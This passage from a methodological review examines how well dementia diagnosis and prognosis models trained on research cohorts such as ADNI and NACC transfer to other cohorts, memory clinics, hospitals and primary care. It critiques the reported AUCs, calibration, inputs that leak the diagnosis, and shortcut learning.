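For each ADNI participant, the researchers looked for an AddNeuroMed participant whose score was within one standard deviation. They chose at random if several people qualified and discarded anyone without a match. Because the choice was partly random, they repeated the procedure 100 times.

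On average, the matched group had 164 people with usable scans, of whom 20 developed dementia. The c-statistic rose to 0.88, which Birkenbihl and colleagues took as evidence that differences between cohorts affect performance. Their interpretation is plausible, but 20 cases are too few to establish it. The standard approximation for an AUC gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.98 for the matched group and 0.71 to 0.91 for the full group. The 100 repetitions don't narrow these intervals, because they draw on the same 30 people who developed dementia.

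The matched result is also higher than the model's 0.83 in ADNI, so greater similarity to ADNI can't fully explain it. Matching also left the groups only roughly similar. Education still differed, and Birkenbihl and colleagues cite earlier work in which a limit of one standard deviation removed about 75% of the initial imbalance, compared with 98% for a limit of 0.2 standard deviations.

Matching made the cohorts more alike on characteristics not used in the matching. Of 200 shared measurements, 136 differed significantly between the full MCI groups and 23 between the matched groups. Part of this drop came from the smaller sample size, since random subsets of the same size differed on 67.

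The unmatched result is more relevant to a clinic. The matched analysis left out about a third of the 244 people, but a doctor has to assess patients whether or not they resemble ADNI participants. A clinic could still use the same regression to find out how many of its patients have a close counterpart in the training data.

### Brain-scan models in Dutch and American cohorts

Bron, Klein and colleagues (2020) came closer to clinical practice in *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis*. They tested ADNI-trained models on patients from specialist memory clinics at the eight Dutch university medical centres, all of whom had joined a research biobank. The models were a neural network and a support vector machine, an older method that finds the boundary that best separates two groups. The table shows the results with scans processed to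 map the brain's grey matter.

| Task | Model | AUC in ADNI | AUC in Dutch patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's dementia or no impairment | Support vector machine | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| | Neural network | 0.933 | 0.876 |
| MCI that progresses or does not | Support vector machine | 0.756 | 0.665 |
| | Neural network | 0.742 | 0.702 |

The progression results are imprecise because only 48 Dutch patients progressed. The confidence interval for the support vector machine runs from 0.58 to 0.76, so the table can't show which type of model transfers better. Follow-up also differed, lasting one to five years in the Netherlands and a fixed three years in ADNI.

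The diagnostic results are more informative, particularly because the Dutch comparison group consisted of memory clinic patients with complaints but no measurable impairment, rather than healthy volunteers. However, this group was on average ten years younger than the patients with Alzheimer's dementia, while the average ages of the two ADNI groups differed by less than a year. Brains shrink with age, so this gap probably made the Dutch groups easier to tell apart and may have hidden a larger loss of accuracy.

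Bron and colleagues also restricted the test to people with complaints only, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia, so it couldn't show how the models perform on patients with other types of dementia. They call the drop in performance minor and attribute it to differences in scanning, country and entry rules. ADNI, for example, used strict cut-offs on cognitive scores and admitted only people whose MCI affected memory. In earlier studies where performance fell much further, the cohorts differed more in their entry rules and diagnostic methods.

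Liu, Masurkar and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable deep learning model for early Alzheimer’s disease detection from structural MRIs*, tested a neural network trained on ADNI on 1,522 people in NACC. This was a good test of scanning differences, because ADNI sites follow a strict protocol while NACC's centres could choose their own settings. For comparison, they built a conventional model from 138 measurements of brain volume and thickness. Each AUC in the table measures how well a model distinguishes one diagnosis from the other two combined.

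| Diagnosis | Neural network, ADNI | Neural network, NACC | Conventional model, ADNI | Conventional model, NACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 0.876 | 0.851 | 0.845 | 0.808 |
| MCI | 0.626 | 0.625 | 0.570 | 0.579 |
| Alzheimer's dementia | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.810 |

The neural network's performance fell little or not at all, but its AUC of 0.63 for MCI is not much better than chance in either cohort, so stable performance alone is no reason to use it. The ADNI figures come from only 90 people, which makes the published confidence intervals, about 0.01 wide, far too narrow. The AUC could differ between the cohorts by several hundredths despite the apparent stability.

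Normal participants in NACC were about five years younger than those with MCI or dementia, which could have made them easier to identify. Liu and colleagues checked this by splitting the cohort at age 70. The AUC for normal cognition was 0.852 in the younger group and 0.861 in the older group, so the age gap probably had little effect. But among APOE ε4 carriers in NACC, the conventional model was better than the neural network at identifying normal cognition and MCI. Liu and colleagues suggest that NACC has more people in the early stages of other brain diseases, which would be an even greater problem in an ordinary clinic.

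### Three tests in OASIS-3

Three papers from 2026 tested ADNI-trained models on OASIS-3, a collection of scans and assessments from 30 years of research at the Knight ADRC. That centre also contributes to NACC, so anyone who tests a NACC-trained model on OASIS-3 should check whether any participants appear in both datasets.

*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) tested six models alongside NITROGEN, a neural network that can use incomplete records without filling in the gaps. The inputs were brain thickness, age, sex, education, APOE and proteins in spinal fluid. Lepcha and colleagues tested AdaptAD, which uses only an MRI scan, along with two variants of AdaptAD and seven methods from other researchers. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's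 Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) tested a model that predicts a person's diagnosis at the next visit from all earlier visits.

| Model | Task | AUC in ADNI | AUC in OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITROGEN and six others | Alzheimer's dementia or normal | 0.913–0.935 | 0.689–0.719 |
| NITROGEN and six others | Any impairment or normal | 0.748–0.802 | 0.639–0.700 |
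| AdaptAD | Normal, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia | 0.745 | 0.780 |
| Next-visit model | Normal, MCI or dementia | 0.969 | 0.881 |
| Next-visit model | MCI or dementia | 0.961 | 0.803 |

All ten methods that Lepcha and colleagues compared, including AdaptAD, did better in OASIS-3 than in ADNI. The weakest method's score rose from 0.616 to 0.753. Since every method improved, OASIS-3 was probably the easier test.

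#### Why AdaptAD's AUC rose

For three diagnoses, Lepcha and colleagues averaged three AUCs, each comparing one diagnosis with the other two combined. This average depends on prevalence, although they describe it as independent, because each AUC changes with the proportions of the two diagnoses in the combined group. An AUC that compares two single diagnoses does not depend on prevalence.

In ADNI, AdaptAD separated normal participants from those with Alzheimer's dementia with an AUC of 0.916, but from those with MCI with an AUC of only 0.685. MCI accounted for 59% of impaired participants in the ADNI comparison and 26% in OASIS-3. Weighting the two AUCs by these shares gives an approximate AUC for normal cognition against any impairment:

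ADNI: 0.59 × 0.685 + 0.41 × 0.916 = 0.78

OASIS-3: 0.26 × 0.685 + 0.74 × 0.916 = 0.86

The AUC would therefore rise by 0.08 even if the model were no better at distinguishing any two diagnoses. The observed AUC in OASIS-3 was 0.846, close to this estimate.

The labels also helped the model separate the groups in OASIS-3. People counted as normal only if they had both a clinician's diagnosis of normal cognition and a CDR of 0, which left out doubtful cases. Lepcha and colleagues also gave no label to 11 people who were diagnosed with another dementia or a reversible cause, or whose diagnosis didn't fit any category. When they defined all three groups by CDR alone, the AUC rose again, from 0.780 to 0.804, with the same model and nearly the same people. Age may have contributed too, because the normal participants in OASIS-3 were more than five years younger than those with Alzheimer's dementia,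 while the two groups in ADNI were about the same age.

#### Why its calibration worsened

AdaptAD's average calibration error rose from 0.045 to 0.167, and it overestimated the probability of impairment across the whole range. Lepcha and colleagues attribute this to prevalence, since 48% of ADNI participants were impaired compared with 26% in OASIS-3. The mismatch was probably larger, because they gave the three diagnoses equal weight when training and calibrating the model, which amounts to assuming that two thirds of people are impaired. The prevalence correction described earlier would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 28% if the starting prevalence were 48%, but to 15% if it were 67%.

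The people with Alzheimer's dementia in OASIS-3 also had milder dementia than those in ADNI. Their average MMSE score was 24.9, compared with 21.3 in ADNI, and two thirds had a CDR of only 0.5. AdaptAD correctly classified 42% of them and labelled another 38% as MCI. A clinic that looked only at the higher AUC would not see that the model missed most people with dementia.

#### Why NITROGEN's AUC fell

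Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues attribute the fall to OASIS-3 having many normal participants and few with Alzheimer's dementia. This imbalance can't explain the fall by itself, because their main task compared only two groups. The same models also kept an AUC of 0.901–0.918 in the Australian AIBL cohort, where Alzheimer's dementia was about as rare (14% of the records in the comparison, against 15% in OASIS-3). Neither cohort supplied spinal-fluid results, so the lack of them can't explain the fall by itself either.

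Differences in the kind of participant are a better explanation. AIBL recruited people in much the same way as ADNI, while OASIS-3 concentrated on the stage before symptoms appear. Cases in OASIS-3 tend to be mild, and some of its normal participants may already have early brain changes. Both would make the cases harder to distinguish from the normal participants.

Even so, this is unlikely to account for the full drop. AdaptAD reached 0.846 in OASIS-3 on a task that should be harder, since it included people with MCI. A simple regression on brain volumes and thickness reached 0.818 in the same test. Models can therefore score well above 0.7 on OASIS-3 participants.

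Differences in how the data were prepared may explain the rest of the fall. Lepcha and colleagues used one scan per person, with strict rules for each label, while Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues used 2,675 records from 1,078 people. The latter group's cohort description also lists 49 records with MCI in one place and no participants with MCI in another. Until someone tests both models on the same records, the fall from above 0.9 to 0.7 is a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate of performance in a clinic.

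#### A test with missing inputs

OASIS-3 lacked six of the cognitive scores that the next-visit model uses, so Hariharan and colleagues gave everyone the ADNI average for each. Some of the drop in AUC must come from this missing information rather than from differences between the participants. The high starting AUC may also overstate how well the model predicts changes in diagnosis, because its inputs include the current diagnosis and CDR scores, and few people change diagnosis between visits.

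Hariharan and colleagues describe OASIS-3 participants as older than those in ADNI, with more established dementia. In the samples that Lepcha and colleagues used, OASIS-3 participants were four years younger than ADNI participants and much less often impaired. The next-visit test used a random 300 people, and the ADNI samples also differed, so a cohort's name does not reliably show who was in a test.

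Hariharan and colleagues also tested whether they could detect when a model's predictions are unreliable. They trained five versions on different resamples of the ADNI data and measured how much the forecasts differed. The forecasts differed more in OASIS-3, and the 30% of cases with the most disagreement contained about 61% of the errors. This measure could help doctors decide which predictions to review, but reviewing only those cases would miss the other 39% of errors.

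### Leaving out one centre at a time

Some developers test a model within a single large cohort by holding back each centre in turn. With 43 centres, for example, they train on 42 and test on the remaining one, 43 times over. This is stricter than holding back random participants, because the model can't learn the local practices of the centre it is tested on.

Moayedikia, Fin and Wiil (2025), in *Dual-Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Prognostication*, tested PROGRESS, a model that estimates from one spinal-fluid sample how soon a person with MCI will develop dementia. They used data from 3,051 NACC participants at 43 centres. They call this cohort "a realistic testbed for evaluating clinical deployment readiness" and report a c-statistic above 0.90 at every centre held out of training.

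Testing a model on another research cohort does cover one serious obstacle to clinical use, the variation in how laboratories measure the spinal-fluid proteins. Laboratories had used different methods since 1980, and Moayedikia and colleagues note that results can vary by as much as 30% between methods. A model that works at a centre it was not trained on works despite at least some of that variation.

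Recruitment is a different matter. Every participant, at every centre, had joined a research programme and undergone a lumbar puncture, which people at higher risk of dementia are less willing to consider. The earlier notation makes the problem precise. Let r(x) for a given centre be the product of two parts:

r(x) = s(x) × t(x)

Here s(x) is the effect of enrolment conditions that all the centres share, such as having to accept a lumbar puncture, and t(x) is the effect of conditions specific to one centre. Leaving out one centre changes t(x) between training and testing. But s(x) is present in both sets of data, so the test can't detect any error it causes, however many centres take part. In a clinic that assesses everyone referred to it, s(x) is absent.

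The results for PROGRESS also need an explanation before anyone relies on them. Its c-statistic was 0.83 overall but above 0.90 at every unfamiliar centre, and a model should not normally do better at every unfamiliar centre than it does overall. The 1,159 participants with MCI averaged 27 per centre, so individual results would be imprecise, but they would scatter on both sides of 0.83. One possible explanation is that the two analyses included different participants. Adding people with normal cognition, for instance, would make the ranking easier.

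Developers could learn more from the same data by splitting participants into training and test sets according to how they enrolled. Because NACC's centres recruit so differently, developers could train a model on centres that recruit mainly from clinics and test it on those that recruit mainly from the community. They could also train on people referred by professionals and test on volunteers. Neither split would remove the selection effects common to everyone who enrolled, but a large fall in performance would show that the model depends on how its participants were recruited.

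## Reading tests in memory clinics and hospitals

Patients come to memory clinics and hospitals for care rather than to join a study, so testing a model there can reveal errors that don't show up in research cohorts. But hospitals rarely record every input a model needs, doctors diagnose without a common protocol, and some groups of patients may be very small. A study from Latvia has all three problems and gives enough detail for readers to work out their effects.

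### A NACC model in a Riga hospital

Kannenieks, Priede and colleagues (2026), in *Development and External Validation of a Machine Learning Model*, trained a classifier on NACC data and tested it at Pauls Stradins Clinical University Hospital in Riga. They used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The inputs were limited to information that the Riga records also contained, and included no brain scans or spinal-fluid tests. Of the 54,025 NACC participants, 80% were used for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for internal testing.

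Neurologists diagnosed the 153 patients in the Riga group between January 2020 and May 2025, using an examination, the patient's history and whatever test results they had. Kannenieks and colleagues took each diagnosis from the codes in the hospital's records.

| | NACC | Riga |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 29.2% | 90.2% |
| MCI | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| Normal cognition | 48.9% | 0% |
| Average age | 74.8 | 80.3 |
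| Average years of education | 15.6 | 13.6 |
| High blood pressure | 55% | 88% |
| History of stroke | 6% | 18% |
| Depression in the last two years | 30% | 8% |
| No MoCA score | 65% | 37% |
| No MMSE score | 51% | 100% |

The Riga patients were older, less educated and in worse physical health, as we would expect outside a research centre. Their low rate of depression is harder to believe. NACC staff collect information about depression from participants at research visits, whereas in hospital records it may appear only if a doctor has diagnosed it.

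Kannenieks and colleagues replaced missing numbers with the median and missing categories with the most common answer. They first had to find NACC's codes for missing answers. Some yes-or-no questions use 0 for no, 1 for yes and 9 for unknown, and a model that uses 9 as a quantity will weight "unknown" nine times as heavily as "yes".

Replacing missing scores with medians is also risky in a clinic, because a patient too impaired to finish a test would receive a typical participant's score. The version tested in Riga avoided this error by leaving out the MMSE, the MoCA and the CDR. The Riga test included 151 patients after excluding the two who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. It excluded them because an earlier version had correctly identified only 35% of people in the closest NACC category.

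| Neurologist's diagnosis | Model's answer: dementia | Model's answer: MCI | Model's answer: normal | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia (138) | 124 | 14 | 0 | 89.9% |
| MCI (13) | 4 | 9 | 0 | 69.2% |

The model agreed with the neurologists on 133 of the 151 patients, or 88.1%.

### What 88% agreement means

Labelling every patient as having dementia would have been right for 138 of 151, or 91.4%. The model was right less often, so its overall accuracy is of very little use. Balanced accuracy is more useful because it gives the two diagnoses equal weight. The model's balanced accuracy is (89.9% + 69.2%) ÷ 2, or about 80%, compared with 50% for labelling every patient as having dementia.

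This suggests that the model can distinguish the two groups, but half of the figure depends on 13 people. The 95% confidence interval around 9 of 13 is roughly 42% to 87%, so the model might detect most patients with MCI or fewer than half of them. The interval for dementia is narrower, from 84% to 94%.

The model's predictive values were less favourable. It labelled 23 patients as having MCI, but most of them (14) had dementia. This was due to the prevalence of each diagnosis among the patients tested. In a clinic with equal numbers of each diagnosis, the same sensitivities would make the MCI label correct 87% of the time.

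Kannenieks and colleagues stress that the model never classified dementia or MCI as normal cognition. A model that could not classify anyone as normal would do equally well on this measure. Their study had no patients with normal cognition, so it could not test whether the model classifies such patients correctly. They included only people whose diagnosis fell into one of the study's categories, which excluded anyone who came to the hospital with memory problems and turned out to be depressed or short of sleep.

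The study therefore gives no estimate of the false alarm rate among such patients. In NACC, the same model labelled 22% of cognitively normal participants as having MCI or dementia. The rate could well be higher among patients with other illnesses.

Sensitivity was higher in Riga than in the NACC test set, where it was 82.6% for dementia and 57.3% for MCI. This doesn't mean the model works better in Riga, because in NACC it could mistake MCI for normal cognition as well as for dementia, while nearly everyone in Riga had symptoms serious enough for a neurologist to diagnose impairment. The increase for MCI could also easily be due to chance.

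### Inputs that contain the diagnosis

Before their work in Riga, Kannenieks and colleagues had trained a version of their model with 55 inputs, including cognitive tests and clinicians' ratings. They ranked the inputs by average SHAP value. The sum of the CDR ratings came first at 0.80, followed by the main change in the person's thinking (0.46), a memory rating (0.25), the MoCA (0.15) and the use of Alzheimer's drugs (0.11). Every other input scored below 0.10.

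The tests and ratings are the strongest predictors largely because clinicians use them to diagnose dementia, and doctors usually prescribe the drugs only after the diagnosis. A hospital can therefore learn little from a model's accuracy with these inputs about how well it would work for undiagnosed patients.

Kannenieks and colleagues measured the effect by retraining the model without the test scores, the CDR and the clinicians' ratings. Both versions in the table classify people as having normal cognition, MCI or dementia, and both results come from the NACC test set.

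| Diagnosis | Sensitivity with these inputs | Sensitivity without them | AUC with them | AUC without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 94.5% | 78.0% | 0.993 | 0.923 |
| MCI | 86.3% | 57.3% | 0.961 | 0.783 |
| Dementia | 89.6% | 82.6% | 0.991 | 0.966 |

Performance fell most for MCI, where the positive predictive value also dropped from 73% to 40%. Dementia was still fairly easy to recognise from the other inputs, which included complaints from patients and their families.

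The text of the study reports a much smaller loss, with overall accuracy falling only from 91.5% to 89.3%. The 89.3% can't be right if the sensitivities are correct, because weighting them by each diagnosis's share of the test set gives about 76% for the reduced model. The same calculation reproduces the 91.5% for the full model.

It is also unclear which inputs the retrained model kept. Its input list excludes clinicians' ratings, but its published SHAP ranking still has them near the top, including the clinician's opinion on whether the person's thinking was impaired. A hospital considering this model should ask for the final list of inputs, so it can check whether each value would exist, in the same form, before the doctor has reached a diagnosis.

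Leaving out clinicians' opinions doesn't fully solve the problem, as a model designed for memory services in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) illustrates. For *A Flexible-Horizon Clinical Decision Support Model for Dementia Early Detection*, Ez-zizi, Seelam and colleagues (2026) asked a consultant psychiatrist to pick NACC variables that these services routinely collect and that need little expert judgement. The final model uses 20 inputs and compares each patient with the 100 most similar people in NACC. It can diagnose current dementia or predict it up to ten years ahead.

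In cross-validation on 47,017 NACC participants, the model diagnosed current dementia with an AUC of 0.959, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81%. The most important input was how independently the person lived. Of the participants with dementia, 20% were fully independent, compared with 90% of those without it. A single-question rule that diagnosed dementia in anyone who was not fully independent would therefore have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

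Loss of independence is part of the definition of dementia, so asking about it is sensible, but doing so makes the high AUC less impressive. It could also cause errors in a clinic where patients need help because of arthritis, stroke or poor sight.

Ez-zizi and colleagues have not tested the model outside NACC, and they state that it isn't ready for clinical use. Even within NACC, its predicted risks were too high. Among people without dementia at the start, it predicted an average two-year risk of 24%, but only 9% of those with a known outcome developed dementia. At ten years, the outcome was known for only 20% of participants. People who developed dementia were counted as soon as a clinician recorded it, but people who stayed well were counted only if they returned ten years later. The observed ten-year rate of 61% must therefore be well above the true risk.

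Missing data can also make a model look too accurate when it is tested on data from the centres where it was trained. In *Enhanced diagnostic interpretation of the MoCA using machine learning*, Gourdeau, Gourdeau and colleagues (2026) trained models on the separate parts of the MoCA, using 17,188 NACC participants. Their best model detected impairment better than the usual cut-off of 26 points, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to 1.61 rather than 1.54. But they had excluded 2,343 visits at which the participant did not complete the test, most often because of clinical or functional limitations. Memory clinics regularly see such patients and still have to assess them.

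### An ADNI marker in Britain and Singapore

*Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction* (Lee, Vaghari and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a model trained on a research cohort can work in memory clinics. The team trained the model on 410 ADNI participants with MCI, 120 of whom progressed to Alzheimer's dementia within three years. It uses only three inputs, all of which clinics can obtain: the MMSE, a memory test, and grey matter density in the region around the hippocampus. The model scores each patient by distance from a typical person whose MCI remained stable. Low scores predict stability, and higher scores predict slow or rapid progression.

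The model had an AUC of 0.84, a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 81% in cross-validation within ADNI. Lee and colleagues then applied the finished model to 272 patients from NHS memory clinics and 605 people from a memory centre in Singapore, and compared its results with the clinics' own diagnoses.

The British patients had no follow-up, so their scores could only be compared with their current diagnoses. The model predicted progression for 97% of those with Alzheimer's disease and 91% of those with other degenerative brain diseases, so a doctor can't use it to tell which disease a patient has.

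Another 58 British patients had either functional memory symptoms, which no brain disease explains, or various other conditions. Research cohorts contain few such people. The model classed 79% of these 58 patients as stable, but only 60% without the brain scan. In ADNI, removing the scan had barely changed the AUC (0.84 with it and 0.83 without). A developer who looked only at ADNI might have dropped the scan to save money, which would have nearly doubled the false alarms in this group, from 21% to 40%.

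Singapore provided the stronger test, because 387 people with normal cognition or MCI had later diagnoses.

| Prediction at the first visit | People | Alzheimer's dementia within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 189 | 0.5% |
| Slow progression | 111 | 18.9% |
| Rapid progression | 87 | 41.4% |

Lee and colleagues don't give an AUC for these people, but the percentages in the table correspond to about 1, 21 and 36 people, which gives an estimated AUC of about 0.83. The same calculation for the doctors' initial diagnoses (normal cognition, mild MCI or moderate MCI) gives about 0.73. The model therefore ranked people about as well in Singapore as in ADNI, and better than the diagnosis alone did.

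The comparison with ADNI slightly favours the Singapore results, because about a third of the Singapore group had normal cognition and rarely progressed, whereas everyone in the ADNI training group had MCI. Among patients with moderate MCI, the model's categories did not differ significantly in risk from the group as a whole. The model was most useful for ruling out progression. A clinic that followed up only people outside the stable group would have missed one of the 58 who progressed, and would have followed up 141 who did not progress within three years.

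Lee and colleagues also suggest that the model could reduce misdiagnosis, because it classed 31–35% of MCI patients as stable and earlier research had found misdiagnosis rates of up to 35%. But the similar percentages don't show that the patients classed as stable had been misdiagnosed. The follow-up in Singapore is much better evidence for the model.

### Routine hospital scans

Models that read brain scans have a harder task in hospitals, where scanners, settings and image quality vary. *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* (Leming, Bron and colleagues, 2023) reports that neural networks tested on research data distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from controls on MRI with 76% to 90% accuracy. This range excludes studies in which information about the test participants had leaked into training. The paper also notes that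 doctors seldom need to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from perfect health, and more often have to recognise an early stage or a different disease.

Results were far worse on scans from 39 hospitals in and around Paris. *Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) tested the same approaches on these scans and on ADNI scans, using diagnostic codes to identify the hospital patients. Image quality and the use of contrast agent, a dye that makes some tissues stand out, had raised the classifiers' balanced accuracy on the hospital scans by more than 17 percentage points, so they seemed at first to work reasonably well. Without those clues, they performed very poorly.

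Doctors order contrast agent more often when they suspect a tumour than when they suspect dementia, so a classifier trained on a hospital's scans can learn that a scan with contrast probably belongs to someone without dementia. It would then score well in that hospital without detecting any sign of dementia in the brain, a problem called shortcut learning. Testing on real patients does not remove the problem if the test scans contain the same shortcut.

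One response is to train on hospital scans and discourage the model from using such clues. Leming, Das and Im (2023), in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, did this with 17,076 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. They penalised the network for retaining information about 11 factors, including age, sex and scanner settings, and tested it on newer scans from the same hospital and on scans from elsewhere. Diagnoses came from codes and medication records. The study did not use a research cohort, so its results show how hard the task is on hospital scans, rather than how well a model transfers from a research cohort to a hospital.

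The researchers trained ten copies of the network and also reported results for just the scans on which the copies strongly agreed. In the table, "age-matched" means equal numbers of people with and without Alzheimer's disease, all over 55 and of similar age.

| Test scans | Accuracy on all scans | Accuracy where the copies agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 73.6% of 18,914 | 90.2% of 5,564 |
| Age-matched | 57.9% of 3,948 | 79.2% of 706 |

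On the full age-matched set, the network was 57.9% accurate, only slightly better than chance, and an ordinary network without the penalty did equally well. Much of the higher accuracy in the first row probably comes from age, because the people with Alzheimer's disease were older. The 90.3% accuracy at a second Boston hospital, highlighted in the study's summary, is based only on the 31 scans, out of about 290, on which the copies agreed. The confidence interval for that figure is 75% to 97%. A clinic would need another way to assess the other nine in ten patients.

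Poor labels may partly explain why accuracy was only 58%. When the same method predicted a person's sex, which is recorded reliably, it was right for 86% of all scans. Hospital codes for Alzheimer's disease are much less reliable, so the true accuracy could be higher.

Martin, Biondo and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly in *Neuroimaging‐based artificial intelligence for predicting dementia progression*. They trained neural networks on MRI scans from NACC, ADNI or both to separate people with Alzheimer's dementia from unimpaired people. They then applied the networks to 1,140 patients of an NHS trust in South London, about 20% of whom were Black and 11% Asian. The patients either received a dementia diagnosis at least three months after the scan or had no dementia in their records.

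Accuracy was between 65% and 69%. This is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients developed dementia, because if two thirds did not, predicting no dementia for every patient would be just as accurate. The task was also harder than in training, since the networks were trained to recognise existing dementia but tested on identifying people who would be diagnosed later.

The timing of diagnoses is better evidence that the networks had learned something useful. After adjustment for age, sex and MMSE score, patients whom a network rated as certain to have Alzheimer's dementia received a diagnosis at 3.6 times (NACC-trained network) to 4.7 times (ADNI-trained network) the rate of those it rated as certain not to. The confidence intervals for these two ratios overlap, so neither cohort is clearly the better source of training data. The results support using the scan as one piece of evidence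 about risk. Although Martin and colleagues call the models effective for NHS patients, an error rate of about one in three is too high for a diagnosis.

Memory clinics have been slow to adopt such tools. *From research to clinical practice* (October 2025), a set of expert guidelines, attributes the limited uptake to a lack of agreement on how to design and introduce them.

### A language-model agent in two Chinese hospitals

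Some newer systems use a large language model to combine the evidence. *AD-CARE* (Hou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks which results a patient has, runs suitable tools, such as one that measures hippocampal shrinkage, and writes a report based on diagnostic guidelines. If a test is missing, the agent works without it instead of filling in a typical value. This suits hospital records better than filling gaps with median values, as in the Riga study.

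AD-CARE combines a general language model with separate tools, so it has no single training cohort. Hou and colleagues tested it on 9,624 cases from four research cohorts and 679 from two hospitals, Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing and a hospital of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou. Each case had a label of normal cognition, MCI or Alzheimer's dementia. The fourth column of the table gives the accuracy of assigning every case the most common label.

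| Source | Cases | Share with MCI | Most common label | AD-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 5,195 | 45% | 45% | 80.4% |
| AIBL | 1,635 | 15% | 73% | 90.9% |
| OASIS | 822 | 0% | 86% | 98.8% |
| Xuanwu | 469 | 24% | 58% | 87.4% |
| Sun Yat-sen | 210 | 15% | 75% | 85.7% |

The agent was more accurate in both hospitals than in ADNI, but the hospitals were probably an easier test because MCI, the hardest of the three labels, was much less common there. At Sun Yat-sen, three quarters of the cases had Alzheimer's dementia, and the agent beat the simplest possible rule by only about 10 percentage points. The result at Xuanwu was much stronger, with a margin of 30 points.

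AD-CARE accepts functional assessments, so its inputs may again contain the diagnosis. Everyone labelled normal at Xuanwu and in OASIS had a CDR of 0, while people with Alzheimer's dementia averaged 1.24 at Xuanwu and 0.64 in OASIS. An agent given the CDR could separate these two groups with little other information. A test with the CDR removed, like that of Kannenieks and colleagues, would show how much the agent depends on it.

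The hospital patients also differed from those at most memory clinics. They were in their sixties on average, about ten years younger than ADNI participants, and none was labelled as having vascular, Lewy body or frontotemporal dementia. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to those diseases.

They also tested whether the agent helps doctors, which few studies of dementia models do. Two neurologists and three radiologists each diagnosed 100 past cases with and without its report. Accuracy rose by 6 to 11 percentage points with the report, for example, from 69% to 79% for the junior neurologist and from 77% to 83% for the senior one. The median time per case fell from 59 seconds to 23. This left little time to check the agent's reasoning, so the doctors may sometimes have accepted its answer without question. To find out whether that is safe, researchers would need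 to report how often doctors changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one after seeing the agent's answer.

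## Reading tests in primary care and the community

By the time patients reach a memory clinic or hospital, another doctor has usually noticed a problem. Most older patients in general practice have no memory complaint, few have dementia, and many of those with dementia are undiagnosed. No published study appears to have tested a model trained on NACC, ADNI or a similar cohort on unselected patients like these, though one may exist. The closest is Kannenieks and colleagues' test in Riga, but its patients had already seen a hospital neurologist.

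Cost is probably one reason sound tests in primary care are rare. Such a test would apply the model to every older patient at several practices and then have clinicians assess all of them, including those with a low predicted risk. Where 5% of patients have dementia, clinicians would need to assess 2,000 people to find 100 cases. Many centre-trained models also need a brain scan or spinal-fluid result, which few general practice patients have.

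Many other models have been tested in primary care and the community, but most were built on population cohorts or health records. Their results show what a model can achieve in these settings and how a test can mislead, but a model trained at research centres may not do as well.

### Pooled results from population studies

In *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models*, Stephan, Brain and colleagues (2026) searched four literature databases up to November 2024 for tests of dementia risk models in population-based cohorts. Each test had to use people from outside the model's development data and predict new dementia at age 60 or later. They found 36 studies of 56 models. Many tests lacked one or more of a model's inputs, so the reviewers pooled only the 17 studies that had them all, which covered 14 models and 98 separate tests.

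The table shows some of the pooled results for dementia of any cause. I² is the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain.

| Model | Main inputs | Tests | Pooled c-statistic (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADaR | Thinking and everyday function | 2 | 0.83 (0.80–0.86) | 0% |
| eRADAR | Routine health records | 2 | 0.81 (0.75–0.85) | 92% |
| Demographic + APOE | Background and APOE | 8 | 0.79 (0.76–0.81) | 74% |
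| Dementia Risk Score (DRS), ages 60–79 | General practice records | 5 | 0.79 (0.75–0.82) | 96% |
| GRS-19 | Genetic risk score | 5 | 0.78 (0.75–0.80) | 52% |
| Brief Dementia Screening Indicator (BDSI) | Age, education, weight, illnesses, everyday function | 13 | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) | 87% |
| CAIDE | Risk factors in midlife, many of them cardiovascular | 12 | 0.60 (0.55–0.64) | 95% |
| DRS, ages 80–95 | General practice records | 3 | 0.58 (0.54–0.61) | 93% |

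The interval for the BDSI describes the average of 13 results. Individual results vary much more, so the range a clinic can expect locally is wider. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.015, which multiplied by √13 gives a standard deviation of about 0.055 between results. The c-statistic in a new test could easily fall anywhere from 0.61 to 0.83.

I² doesn't measure this spread directly. Another record-based model, RxDx, had an I² of 99% across seven tests, but the same calculation gives a standard deviation of only 0.04. Its test databases were so large that chance could explain almost none of even this small variation.

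Several of the pooled scores are not comparable. RADaR's is the highest, but it comes from two US research cohorts that closely matched the development data, and there is little evidence on the model's calibration. The results for GRS-19 and the demographic model come from one study by Chouraki and colleagues in which the outcome was Alzheimer's disease, although the meta-analysis lists them under dementia of any cause. GRS-19, a genetic score, did not clearly outperform the simpler demographic model.

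CAIDE's average is low partly because it has been tested on people older than those it was developed for, and over shorter periods. Its developers followed Finns aged 39–64 for 20 years and reported a c-statistic of 0.77. The c-statistic was only 0.54 in Rotterdam, where participants were 55 or older and were followed for five years. It was at least 0.70 in two British cohorts whose ages and follow-up were closer to those of the original study. A model trained at a research centre could also perform poorly if a practice used it on patients of a different age or over a different period.

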